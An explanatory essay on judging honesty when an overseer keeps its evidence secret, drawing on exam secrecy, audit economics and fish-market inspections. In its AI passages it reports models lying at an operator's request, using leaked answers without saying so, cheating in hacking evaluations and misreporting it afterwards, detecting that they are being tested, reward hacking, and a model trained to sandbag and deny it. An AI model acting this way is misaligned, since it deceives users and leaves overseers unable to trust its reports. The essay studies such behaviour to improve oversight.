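# Eliciting honesty when the overseer cannot reveal its reasons or evidence

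## The problem: judging honesty without showing the evidence

Employers, regulators, examiners and AI developers all rely on reports from parties who know things that they do not. A firm knows what it emits, and a student knows whether she understood the material or memorised an answer. The overseer is whoever judges such a party and decides its reward or penalty. The agent is the party being judged, which may be a person, a firm or an AI model. Overseers ordinarily keep agents honest with an audit, a costly check that reveals, with some error, whether a report was true. An audit deters lying when the expected penalty outweighs the gain, and the agent also learns from it if the overseer explains what it found. Often the overseer cannot explain, because it has to keep its questions, methods or discussions confidential. The agent then receives only a coarse outcome (a pass or fail, a rank or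 a single score) without reasons.

### An examination and a lie test

A university exam can be seen as a test of honesty, because a student who gives a correct answer implicitly claims to know the subject. *Feedback, fairness, and validity* (2022) describes how Charité, a large medical school in Berlin, draws its multiple-choice exams from a bank of more than 20,000 questions. Staff pick the topics at random, fill up to 80% of them with old questions from the bank and write new questions for the rest. Until 2017 the school collected every paper after the exam and published no answer key. From autumn 2017 students could take their papers home and look up the answers online, while the school kept reusing questions.

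In the AI case, a developer wants to know whether its model lies. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, includes a score on MASK, a standard set of test tasks that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues built to catch lies and described in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). Each task centres on a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to assert something false. To establish what the model believes, the tester also asks about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. A reply under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, but not if it is evasive or if the neutral answers disagree with each other.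 When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to cases where the operator's standing instructions called for a false claim, for example that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claim as false in its written reasoning but made it anyway because the response seemed low in harm.

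Developers base their judgement on several methods, not one such test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, and describes the shortcomings of each.

### Why an overseer stays silent

The plainest reason to withhold evidence is that the overseer may need to use it again, and a question that future candidates have seen no longer measures what it used to. The US body that writes the bar exam for lawyers hires a web-crawling service before and after each sitting to look for questions that candidates have reconstructed, and The Bar Examiner's *Test and Information Security* treats any disclosure, innocent or deliberate, as a threat to the future of those questions. The problem is worse for AI tests, because developers train models on huge quantities of text, which can include published tests. *Ensuring mutual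 privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that even an unpublished test is exposed once an outside evaluator sends the questions to a model running on the developer's own servers, because the evaluator has to trust that nobody keeps a copy. For that reason the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

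An overseer may also need to keep its method secret. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which put software in some of its cars that used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect official emissions tests. The software let the emission controls underperform at all other times. Its inputs precisely matched the published test procedure. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen could not have cheated so exactly without knowing the procedure so well, though they acknowledge good reasons for publishing it.

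An overseer may also need to withhold evidence for reasons unrelated to reusing the test. The evidence may belong to a colleague who gave a tip in confidence, a patient whose record exposed a false claim, or a government agency that supplied classified material for a cybersecurity test. A detailed explanation can identify the source even if it omits the name. The verdict may also come from a discussion among examiners or members of a disciplinary panel, who would speak less freely if the agent could read the minutes. Some of these reasons for secrecy last longer than others. An examiner who will never reuse a question can publish it the next day, while an informant's name may have to stay secret permanently.

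Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping a test secret from the party being tested. The first is that outsiders can judge the test's quality only if they can see it, and the second is that the tested party can help if it knows the method. They quote Anthropic staff who, after reading an outside audit of one of the company's models, realised they could have made the audit more successful had they known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators and giving them better access, so that quality control does not depend on showing the test to the tested party.

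### What can stay hidden

"Secret testing" covers several different secrets, and an overseer can keep some of them while giving up others.

| What can stay hidden | In the medical exam | In the lie test |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The pass mark and the marking scheme | What counts as a lie, and how many are too many |
| The items or occasions checked | Which questions from the bank will come up | Which conversations are tests |
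| The evidence behind a verdict | Which answers were wrong, and the answer key | The neutral answers and the comparison with them |
| The verdict | Pass or fail | The honesty rate |

A coarse outcome reveals the verdict, or a less detailed version of it, but not the evidence. Whether to reveal the rule or the items is a separate choice. At Charité, the rule was public: each question had one best answer, and candidates needed 60% to pass. The items were secret until the day of the exam, when the candidates saw them once. In the strictest arrangement, the overseer hides the rule, the items and the evidence, and the agent has to work out what it did wrong from only a "fail".

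When a model takes a lie test, its honesty rate usually goes only to the developer. The result affects the model only if the developer uses it to train or select the next version. An outside evaluator who runs the test has to consider two agents, since the model may lie and the developer may tune the model to the test.

An overseer can withhold information from an agent without lying to it. An examiner who says "some of these questions are old, and I will not tell you which" has asserted nothing false, but one who says that every question is new when most are old has lied. Opacity means deliberately leaving the agent uncertain about how the overseer will judge it, which requires only withholding information. AI tests often go further and present invented situations as real. MASK, for example, avoids stock names such as "John Doe", which make a prompt look like a test, and uses realistic situations,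 such as grant proposals and press statements, in which a falsehood could plausibly mislead someone.

An overseer who wants to be trusted without revealing its reasons or evidence can commit in advance to a rule or test in a way that others can later verify. For example, an examiner might deposit the sealed paper and answer key with a third party before the exam.

### Three aims that conflict

An overseer in this position wants to maintain secrecy, to give informative feedback so that an honest agent can improve and a wronged one can object, and to resist gaming. Gaming means raising the measured result without doing better at what the measure stands for. The exam shows that, for each pair of these aims, an overseer can achieve one without the other.

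The most direct conflict is between secrecy and feedback. To show a student what she misunderstood, the examiner has to show her the question and the right answer, and she can pass both on to other students. Before 2017, Charité kept its exam questions secret and did not give students this feedback.

Disclosing questions as feedback then made the school's exams somewhat easier to game. *Feedback, fairness, and validity* compares 10,148 uses of questions between 2017 and 2019. Students answered 66% of new questions correctly, 71% of reused questions that the school had never disclosed, and 83% of reused questions that it had. It is better to compare each question with its own first use. On that measure, disclosed questions became 11 percentage points easier, while undisclosed ones became one point harder. So the gap between 66% and 71% probably arose because the reused questions were easier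 to begin with, and secrecy had mostly worked. Some of the 11 points may reflect learning rather than gaming, because students who work through old questions with the answers also learn some medicine, and the figures cannot separate the two. Disclosed questions were even slightly better at distinguishing strong students from weak ones, possibly because strong students memorise more, so this kind of inflation distorts a ranking less than it distorts results against a fixed pass mark.

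Keeping a test secret can make it easier to game. *Re-using questions in classroom-based assessment* (Joncas, St-Onge and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,629 reused questions over five years at a Canadian medical school that had not officially disclosed them. The share of correct answers rose from 79.8% at first use to 85.2% at the fourth. Differences between year groups or better teaching could explain part of the rise, but the most likely cause is students passing questions down to the next year. A secret question bank that leaks is in one respect worse than a published one, because the advantage goes to students with the right friends and the examiner does not know which questions students already know. Leakage is the general name for what an agent learns about a hidden test or rule from the results it receives, and a candidate who remembers questions adds a second channel to it.

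A large question bank can partly substitute for secrecy. Charité's bank holds roughly 2,000 candidate questions for each exam, more than almost anyone could memorise perfectly. An examiner who can afford a fresh exam every time also avoids most of the conflict. South Korea's medical licensing exam disclosed its questions and did not reuse them, and an earlier study that *Feedback, fairness, and validity* cites found no significant change in performance or pass rates. But good questions are usually expensive, so the conflict often remains.

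### Lies, mistakes and misconduct

A false statement can be a lie or a mistake. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A mistake is a sincere statement of a false belief. An overseer who checks statements only against the truth cannot tell a lie from a mistake, and will reward knowledge rather than honesty. Across 27 models from early 2025, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

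MASK infers a model's beliefs from its replies when it isn't under pressure, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would pass. It also counts only false assertions, not omissions, which can be just as misleading. Anthropic tests separately for one kind of omission. It gives models programming tasks whose files happen to contain the solution, and checks whether the model tells the user where its answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time.

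The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets models hacking exercises with explicit limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those limits as cheating if it serves as a shortcut to the goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every model cheated some of the time, with rates over 475 runs per model ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. It then asked the models for a self-report, an agent's own account of what it did and where it fell short. The models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

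An agent can break the rules and admit it, break them and deny it, or break them without realising. AISI allows that some of its models may have misunderstood what was permitted. Whether they did hardly matters to an overseer who only wants a valid measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations that violating the evaluator's intent spoils a result, whatever the model understood. Gaming therefore does not require dishonesty, and an overseer who wants to elicit honesty has to care both whether the model broke the rules and whether it was honest about it.

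### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that produces text piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each score is a coarse outcome given without reasons, and training repeats this process a great many times. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the scoring rule, because the adjustments reinforce whatever scores well.

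Developers use preference learning to train models on qualities that no program can score. People compare two answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. If raters prefer confident falsehoods because they cannot recognise them as false, the training rewards the model for producing them.

Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out while working on a task. In Anthropic's lie test, it showed the model recognising a claim as false. It was less useful to AISI, whose models often cheated without any written reasoning about it. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and researchers can read them when they have access to the model itself, not just its replies.

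A detector is a classifier that scores how likely a model's output is to be deceptive, based on its text or the model's activations. To test a detector, researchers need outputs they know are lies. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses models instructed to lie about facts they know, along with 13 models trained to hide a behaviour. One of these 13 models does badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language, and denies this when asked. A detector's true positive rate is the share of lies it catches. A high rate alone doesn't show that a detector works, because one that flags every output also catches every lie.

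A developer never uses the items or results of a held-out test to train or select its model. MASK has 1,000 public examples and 500 that its makers hold back, so a much better score on the public set than on the private one suggests overfitting. Anthropic's figure comes from the public set. Holding a test out keeps its questions from the model during training, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. By Anthropic's own scoring, it shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, though *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises that scoring as unclear.

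## Secret inspections and when they make honesty pay

An overseer who audits at random can publish its rules, its penalties and even how often it checks, hiding only which reports it will check next. Tax authorities and traffic police have long worked this way, and economists have studied when random checks make honesty the better choice for the agent and when they fail to.

### The deterrence condition

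Suppose that a lie gains the agent g, that the overseer detects it with probability p, and that detection costs the agent K. An agent who knows these numbers and cares only about the average outcome lies whenever g exceeds p × K. Audits therefore deter lying when

p × K ≥ g

The probability p depends on how often the overseer checks and how often a check exposes a lie. An employer who audits 20% of expense claims and recognises half of the false ones detects 10% of lies, so the penalty must be at least ten times the gain. When a developer runs a detector on a model's outputs during training, p likewise depends on the detector's true positive rate.

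K covers everything the agent loses on detection, including the gain itself if the overseer takes it back. If the overseer only corrects the lies it finds, K equals g, and the condition holds only if p is 1. At any lower p, the agent can expect to gain from lying, because being caught leaves it no worse off than if it had been honest.

### Whether to announce where inspections fall

The economist Lazear (2004) showed in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* that an overseer with few inspectors should sometimes reveal where they are. Suppose a city has ten roads and two patrols, each of which covers one road and catches everyone who speeds there. Speeding on a road is worth 10 to a driver. If the city keeps the patrols' locations secret, a driver on any road has a 2 in 10 chance of meeting one.

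With a fine of 40, the expected fine under secrecy is 8. That is less than 10, so drivers speed on all ten roads. If the city instead announces where the patrols are, drivers obey on those two roads, where they would certainly be fined 40 for speeding, but speed on the other eight. With a fine of 60, the expected fine under secrecy is 12, so drivers obey on all ten roads, whereas announcing the patrols would still make them obey on only two.

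In general, with G patrols, Z roads, a gain of V from speeding and a fine of K, announcing is better when KG/Z < V < K. The first inequality means that secret patrols deter nobody, and the second means that drivers would not speed if they were certain to be fined. In this example, the better policy switches abruptly from announcing to secrecy at a fine of 50, because every driver gains the same amount from speeding. Adding patrols can also cause the switch. At a fine of 40, a third patrol raises the expected fine to 12 and makes secrecy the better policy.

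A tax authority faces the same choice, but it may also want the revenue. Suppose a tax return has ten items with 10 due on each, the authority can check two, and the penalty is 40 for each false item it finds. If it keeps the choice of items secret, the taxpayer cheats on all ten and pays 80 in penalties. If it announces the two items, the taxpayer reports them honestly, pays 20 and cheats safely on the other eight. The authority therefore collects four times as much under secrecy, even though secrecy deters no lies. Lazear doesn't regard this as trickery, since taxpayers know the odds and choose to take the risk, but an overseer who keeps the fines may have little interest in honesty.

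In an exam, the topics correspond to roads and the questions to patrols. The gain from "speeding" is the effort a student saves by not learning a topic, and the fine is what the student loses by failing to answer a question on it. Fast learners save little effort by skipping a topic, so they will study everything that might come up. Slow learners may study nothing if the exam topics are secret, but would at least learn those topics if the teacher announced them. Lazear uses this to explain why primary schools list the ten words for Friday's spelling test while graduate schools may announce only the general subject.

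His model also lets the effort of learning vary by topic and student. One of his examples has 100 topics, 10 questions, a penalty of 0.5 for not knowing an answer, and an effort per topic that ranges from 0 to 1. If the teacher keeps the questions secret, the expected penalty for not learning a topic is only 0.05. If most topics are hard, his assumptions imply that the average student learns 2.5 topics when the teacher announces the questions and 0.25 when the teacher doesn't. If most are easy, the student learns 7.5 topics with an announcement and 9.75 without one.

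These results concern only the incentives a test creates, and Lazear sets aside the information it provides. A student who scores full marks on ten announced topics has shown nothing about the other ninety. The same is true of an agent who reports honestly on two announced items out of ten. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent is honest in general therefore loses more by announcing the items than Lazear's comparison includes.

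### Publicised crackdowns

An overseer can also announce a period or place of heavier checking and keep the details secret. Police call this a crackdown. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, asked why it could make sense to concentrate checks on an arbitrary group that is no more likely to offend than anyone else.

They imagine 100 citizens, of whom half would never commit a crime and half would commit one unless they were certain the police would catch them. The police can't tell the two groups apart and can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, which deters none of the potential offenders, and 50 people commit crimes. Suppose instead that half the citizens in each group have brown eyes and half have blue, and the police announce they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else. The 25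 potential offenders with brown eyes then commit no crimes and the 25 with blue eyes still do, so the same number of checks halves the crime rate.

Concentration works here because a 50% chance of a check deters nobody, while a 100% chance deters everybody. When the first few checks provide most of the deterrence, the police do better to spread them evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the best policy never needs more than two levels of checking. They also point out that Lazear considered only schemes with no checks in the unannounced part, though keeping some there is often better.

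A crackdown also works only if people know which group they are in and cannot leave it. People cannot easily change their eye colour, but a firm that knows its regulator will check every invoice from March can move its false invoices to April.

Eeckhout and colleagues applied the theory to speed controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced a stretch of motorway and a six-hour window in the media, but hid the radar and did not reveal which direction or hours it would cover. On the two main motorways, a driver's chance of passing an active radar was about 20% and 24% during announced periods, compared with 0.8% and 1.7% at other times. Normally, 3% to 5% of drivers sped. Announcements reduced that share by between a twentieth and a fifth, depending on the motorway and the statistical model.

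The police did not randomise the announcements, but they planned them at least a month ahead and rotated them fairly mechanically, so they were probably not reacting to changes in speeding. The effect is modest for such a large increase in risk. Many of the remaining speeders presumably either had not heard the announcement or had accepted the risk. The data also can't establish that crackdowns work better than an even spread of controls, because they cover only two levels of checking and don't show how drivers would behave at levels in between.

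### Choosing which reports to check

An overseer who audits reports can read them before choosing which to audit, whereas speed patrols have to choose a road before anyone drives on it. Some reports are much more tempting to fake than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an overseer who pays benefits according to what applicants claim and sets a separate audit rate for each kind of claim.

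In their simplest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant the overseer catches falsely claiming the higher payment pays a penalty of 4. Nobody would falsely claim the lower payment, so auditing those claims is useless. If the overseer audits high claims at rate p, an applicant entitled to 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4p by lying. Lying stops paying once p exceeds 1/4. This is the same deterrence condition as before, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4.

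At an audit rate of exactly 1/4, low applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the overseer, whose payoff is then 0.25. Just above 1/4, the payoff jumps to almost 1.875, then falls slowly as the overseer pays for extra audits that deter no more lies. The best policy is therefore to audit slightly more than a quarter of the high claims. If a third kind of claim paid 3 and carried a penalty of 5, the overseer would have to audit 40% of those, because a low applicant would gain 2 by making one falsely. Higher claims therefore usually require more frequent audits, unless their penalties rise fast enough to offset the larger gain.

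With a fixed audit budget, each additional false claim lowers the chance that any one claim is checked. Suppose the example has 100 applicants and the overseer has the budget for 20 audits. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims, the audit rate is 40%, and lying does not pay. If everyone claims the higher payment, the audit rate is only 20%, and lying pays for each low applicant. Either situation can therefore persist. Das and colleagues prove that up to a critical budget, here 25 audits, no way of allocating the audits can rule out everyone making the highest claim. With 30 audits, the overseer can rule this out by promising to spend the whole budget on high claims if there are more of them than expected, because the audit rate then never falls below 30%. To make that promise, the overseer needs a good idea of how many honest high claims to expect.

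Preventing every lie is not always worthwhile. In the simulations by Das and colleagues, the policy that was best for the overseer and applicants together involved less auditing and allowed more false claims than the policy that was best for the overseer alone.

### The cost of false positives

Das and colleagues assume that an audit never mistakes an honest report for a lie, and under that assumption a heavier penalty can only help. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, drop it in part of their analysis. They consider a lender or admissions office that scores applicants on several features, some of which applicants can fake. The office chooses how to weight the features and how often to audit each one. (Whether it should also hide the weights is a separate matter.)

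An applicant in their model compares the cost of faking with the cost of improving. In one example, a rejected applicant can reach the pass mark by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflating reported income at a cost of 0.3, or inflating reported assets at a cost of 0.2. Detection costs the applicant 2, which includes the lost acceptance. A 5% chance of detection adds only 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so the applicant inflates assets. A 40% chance adds 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The office has to audit both income and assets, because an applicant who can no longer fake one will switch to the other.

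To study false positives, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use a simpler case in which unqualified applicants can only fake or give up. Suppose that half the applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, faking lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2 and detection again lowers it by 2. Faking is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 40%. Suppose also that the audit wrongly flags honest applicants at a tenth of the rate at which it detects fakes. By their formula, the office decides correctly in about 68% of cases when the detection rate is just below 40%, because every unqualified applicant still fakes and most succeed. At 40% they all give up, and the share of correct decisions rises to 98%. If the office raises the detection rate to 100%, that share falls to 95%, because there are no fakers left to deter and the extra audits only flag honest people. The best audit level is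 therefore the lowest one that deters faking, provided that the benefit of deterrence outweighs the harm from false flags. If false flags are common enough and penalties heavy enough, honest applicants stop applying too.

False positives also affect the choice between frequent audits and heavy penalties. Agents respond only to the expected penalty, p × K, so a 40% chance of losing 2 deters them as well as a 4% chance of losing 20. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers few audits and the heaviest penalty the law allows. This saves money and wrongly flags fewer people, but each of them suffers far more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm grows faster than the penalty, so a planner who counts that harm chooses a milder penalty and more audits. The planner's choice seems safer for an overseer who keeps its evidence secret, since a wrongly accused agent will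 find it hard to object.

Agents also differ in how much they stand to lose. If all of them face the same audit rate, raising it first deters those with the most to lose, and deterring the rest may not be worth the extra audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that an audit policy has not necessarily failed if some agents still game it.

### Secret inspections in Chilean fish markets

The models assume that agents know the audit rate and can only lie or tell the truth. Real agents have to learn the rate, and they can also learn how to get past the auditor. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested both kinds of learning in a randomised experiment with Chile's national fish service. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, each September while it reproduces. The experiment covered 106 groups of vendors, each rotating between several street markets during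 the week. In September 2015, inspectors visited 83 of the groups, and the other 23 served as a comparison. Vendors caught with fresh hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The researchers randomly assigned 39 groups to visits on a fixed schedule, such as every Tuesday at ten, and 44 to visits on days that varied from week to week. They also varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. To measure illegal sales, they sent 29 trained "mystery shoppers", mostly women in their forties, to try to buy hake. The shoppers didn't know which markets were under inspection.

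| Type of inspection | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable schedule | −19 percentage points |
| Predictable schedule | −6 points (not statistically distinguishable from zero) |
| Once a week | −16 points |
| Twice a week | −7 points (not statistically distinguishable from zero) |

The difference between unpredictable and predictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors on a fixed schedule learned which market the inspectors visited and sold hake in the others. The fine was large compared with the profit from a day's hake, so the result fits Lazear's condition for when secrecy should do better. The test is indirect because the fish service never announced the fixed schedule, so vendors had to work it out. Like Lazear, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak find in their own model that an overseer with too few inspectors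 does better in the long run by concentrating on one market.

More frequent visits appeared to do less good, although the difference between one and two visits a week could be chance (p = 0.28). This is probably because vendors learned something about the inspectors from each visit. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to accept this claim, even though many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh. After four visits, almost every vendor who still sold hake was doing one or the other. Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake by 18 points but all sales by only 13, and the second figure is not statistically different from zero. An overseer who counted only the hake on display would have overestimated the inspections' success. A leaflet, poster and letter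 campaign asking consumers not to buy hake cut all sales by about as much as the inspections did, and did not lead vendors to hide or freeze their fish.

Other audits have failed because people adapted in similar ways. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a study from Ecuador in which the tax authority obtained better information about firms' revenues. The firms reported higher revenues, but also higher costs, and paid the same tax as before. In another study they cite, a scheme to punish absent nurses worked at first but had no effect 18 months later, because health officials had found ways to undermine it.

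J-PAL, the research network that supported the experiment, reports in *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* that infrequent, unpredictable visits appeared to be the most cost-effective policy. The fish service has since made its inspections less predictable and concentrated them on the most important markets.

### When agents misjudge the odds

Agents respond to the audit rate they believe in, which may be far from the real rate when audits are secret. On the ten roads with a fine of 60, the real chance of meeting a patrol is 20%, and secrecy should deter speeding on every road. But a driver who believes the chance is 10% expects a fine of only 6 and speeds. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti similarly point out that if agents believe the audit rate is at or below its true level, hiding it can only weaken deterrence for the same spending.

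Agents can also overestimate the inspection rate. With a fine of 40, a driver who believes the chance of inspection is 30% expects a fine of 12 and obeys, even though the true expected fine is 8. Some criminologists think brief crackdowns work as bluffs, leaving people to overestimate the risk after the police have withdrawn. One of them warns that the bluff stops working if it is overused. Eeckhout and colleagues built their theory partly to show that crackdowns can work even if nobody overestimates the risk.

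Experience gradually corrects both mistakes. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model vendors who combine an initial belief with the share of days on which they have seen an inspector. Suppose the driver who believes in a 10% chance learns in the same way, and her initial belief carries as much weight as 20 trips on which she met 2 patrols. If she now meets a patrol on every fifth trip, she needs 40 trips before her estimate reaches one in six, where speeding stops being worthwhile. The driver who believes in a 30% chance, with equal weight, needs only 20 trips to learn that speeding is worthwhile at a fine of 40. Something like this happened in Chile, where a few vendors in markets without inspections sold "frozen" hake in the first week of the ban and then stopped bothering with the disguise, apparently because they had realised that nobody was coming.

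An overseer that audits often enough to deter lying therefore has good reason to publish its audit rate and hide only which reports it will check. If the rate is too low, keeping it secret may deter some agents until they have seen enough inspections to estimate it.

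## Hiding the scoring rule

An overseer can publish how it judges reports but hide which ones it will check, or it can tell the agent that it measures everything but hide how much each measurement counts. The magazine U.S. News ranks American law schools by a published formula. In 2013, reputation carried 40% of the weight, selectivity 25%, graduates' success in finding work 20% and faculty resources 15%. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how schools exploited the formula. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance-test score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Legal scholars argued that a vaguer formula would be harder to game, and U.S. News signalled that it would reveal less. In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had recommended much the same for civil service exams, to make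 candidates learn the whole syllabus.

### A coin toss between two tasks

Hidden weights also make the agent's reward less predictable. A risk-averse agent, which would accept a smaller certain payment to avoid a gamble, will want compensation for that. Ederer and colleagues modeled when the benefit of hiding the weights outweighs this drawback. In their model, a risk-averse agent does two tasks, and the overseer can measure the results of both. Only the agent knows which task is easier for it. The overseer wants both done, so extra work on one does not fully make up for neglect of the other.

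Suppose a health ministry wants a hospital to cut both waiting times and infections. An hour on one task costs the hospital 1.5 times as much as an hour on the other, but the ministry doesn't know which task is more expensive. If the hospital spends *a* hours on the cheaper task and *b* hours on the more expensive one, its total cost is ½(*a* + 1.5*b*)². For simplicity, suppose the ministry measures exactly how many hours' worth of results the hospital produces on each task.

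If the ministry publishes equal weights and pays 40 for each hour's worth of results, the hospital spends 40 hours on its cheaper task and none on the other. It stops there because another hour on the cheaper task would cost 40, the same as it would earn, while an hour on the more expensive task would cost 60 and also earn 40.

Suppose the ministry announces that a coin toss will decide which task counts. It will pay 100 for each hour's worth of results on that task and nothing for the other, and the hospital learns the outcome only after doing the work. A hospital that cared only about its average payment would still do only the cheaper task. A risk-averse hospital would have reason to work on the more expensive task too, because money is worth more to it when it would otherwise be paid little, and that work insures it against the coin landing on the more expensive task.

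Ederer and colleagues derive two equations for how far the hospital goes. Let β be the rate of pay on the task that counts, k the fraction of that rate paid on the other task, λ the relative cost of the dearer task and r the agent's risk aversion. If the agent works on both tasks at all, then

a + λb = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ)

rβ(1 − k)(a − b) = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)]

Here β is 100, k is 0, λ is 1.5 and r is 0.0004. With this r, the hospital would pay about 195 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses it 1,000. The first equation gives a + 1.5b = 40, so the hospital's total cost is the same as before. The second gives a gap of about 10 hours between the tasks. Together, they mean the hospital spends about 22 hours on the cheaper task and 12 on the more expensive one.

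Suppose each hour on the less favoured task is worth 75 to the ministry and each hour on the other is worth 25. Under both schemes, the ministry has to cover the hospital's cost of 800, and under the coin toss it has to pay another 51 to compensate the hospital for the risk. With published equal weights, the ministry gains 1,000 and is left with 200. With the coin toss, it gains about 1,448 and is left with 597. Lowering the rate to 25 would improve the published scheme, but the ministry would still be left with only about 313.

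The ministry might instead publish two contracts and let the hospital choose, hoping the choice will reveal which task is cheaper for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that no such menu can get both types of hospital to work on both tasks. To make a hospital willing to do its more expensive task, a contract has to pay 1.5 times as much for it. That contract is even more attractive to a hospital that finds the same task cheap, which will choose it and do only that task. In this example, the best menu leaves the ministry with at most about 334.

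The ministry can raise k to pay more for the task that loses the toss, but this lowers the hospital's risk and so gives it less reason to balance its effort. Once k reaches 1/λ, here two-thirds, the hospital abandons the more expensive task again. Very unequal weights also make the hospital's pay less predictable when measurements are noisy, because pay then depends mostly on one figure instead of on two whose errors partly cancel.

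The scheme works even if the ministry does not toss the coin fairly. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues let the overseer choose the weights after seeing the results. The overseer then pays the higher rate on whichever task costs it less, usually the one the agent has neglected, which gives the agent even more reason to balance its effort.

### When published weights work better

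Ederer and colleagues prove that a published contract beats the coin toss if any one of three conditions holds:

- The agent has no private knowledge to exploit. If the ministry knows which task is dearer, it can pay 1.5 times as much for that task and get balanced effort without a gamble. If both tasks cost the same, equal weights are enough.
- The agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks. A hospital that would pay only about 50 to avoid a coin toss for 1,000 spends all its time on the cheaper task, and the ministry compensates it for a gamble that has achieved nothing.
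- The overseer does not care enough about balance. If an hour on either task is worth 50 to the ministry, the published scheme leaves it with 1,200 and the coin toss with 850.

They also identify three settings in which the coin toss beats every published contract in their model, if the overseer wants balance strongly enough. In the first, the agent's two tasks differ only slightly in cost. With published equal weights, the agent would still put all its effort into the cheaper task, but a very mild gamble restores balance. In the second, the agent is extremely risk-averse and the measurements are precise. In the third, the measurement errors are either tiny or nearly identical for both tasks, so the overseer loses little by making the weights very unequal. As each setting becomes more extreme, the overseer's payoff approaches what it would get if it knew which task was cheaper (800 for the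 ministry). The proofs cover only these extremes, but the numerical results for intermediate cases follow the same pattern.

The comparison leaves out an important alternative. Ederer and colleagues consider only contracts that add up the results with fixed weights. They acknowledge that a more complicated published formula could give the agent the same incentives for less money, but they exclude such formulas because people find them hard to understand. Some of these formulas are simple, though. If the ministry promised to pay 100 for each hour's worth of the weaker result, the hospital would spend 16 hours on each task and the ministry would be left with the full 800. Before hiding its weights, an overseer that can measure both tasks well should therefore consider publishing a rule that rewards balance.

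The condition on risk aversion is a particular problem for AI models. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest average score, so the model becomes roughly indifferent to risk. Drawing the scoring weights at random for each attempt would therefore have much the same effect as training on their average.

### Why risk aversion can also count against opacity

In the ministry's case, opacity is more valuable when the agent is more risk-averse. In *Opaque Contracts*, Haupt and Hitzig (2023) reach the opposite conclusion about a different kind of hidden rule. They imagine a firm with two divisions of equal size. Because of taxes and administration, a dollar of bonus costs the firm four times as much in one division as in the other. Employees who meet a target get a bonus, and those who expect a larger bonus work harder.

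If a met target is worth 1 to the firm and it publishes a separate bonus for each division, its best bonuses are 1/3 in the expensive division and 4/3 in the cheap one, which give it a payoff of about 0.58. It can instead truthfully tell all employees that half of those who meet the target will receive 1/4 and the other half 2, without mentioning that the division decides who gets which. Everyone then works equally hard, and the payoff rises to about 0.60. Employees in the expensive division work harder than before for a smaller bonus, while those in the cheap division work less hard for a larger one, which costs the firm little.

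Haupt and Hitzig define the value of opacity as the firm's payoff from its best opaque scheme minus its payoff from its best transparent one. They prove that this value falls to zero as employees become more risk-averse, because the firm has to offer them more and more to make up for the uncertainty.

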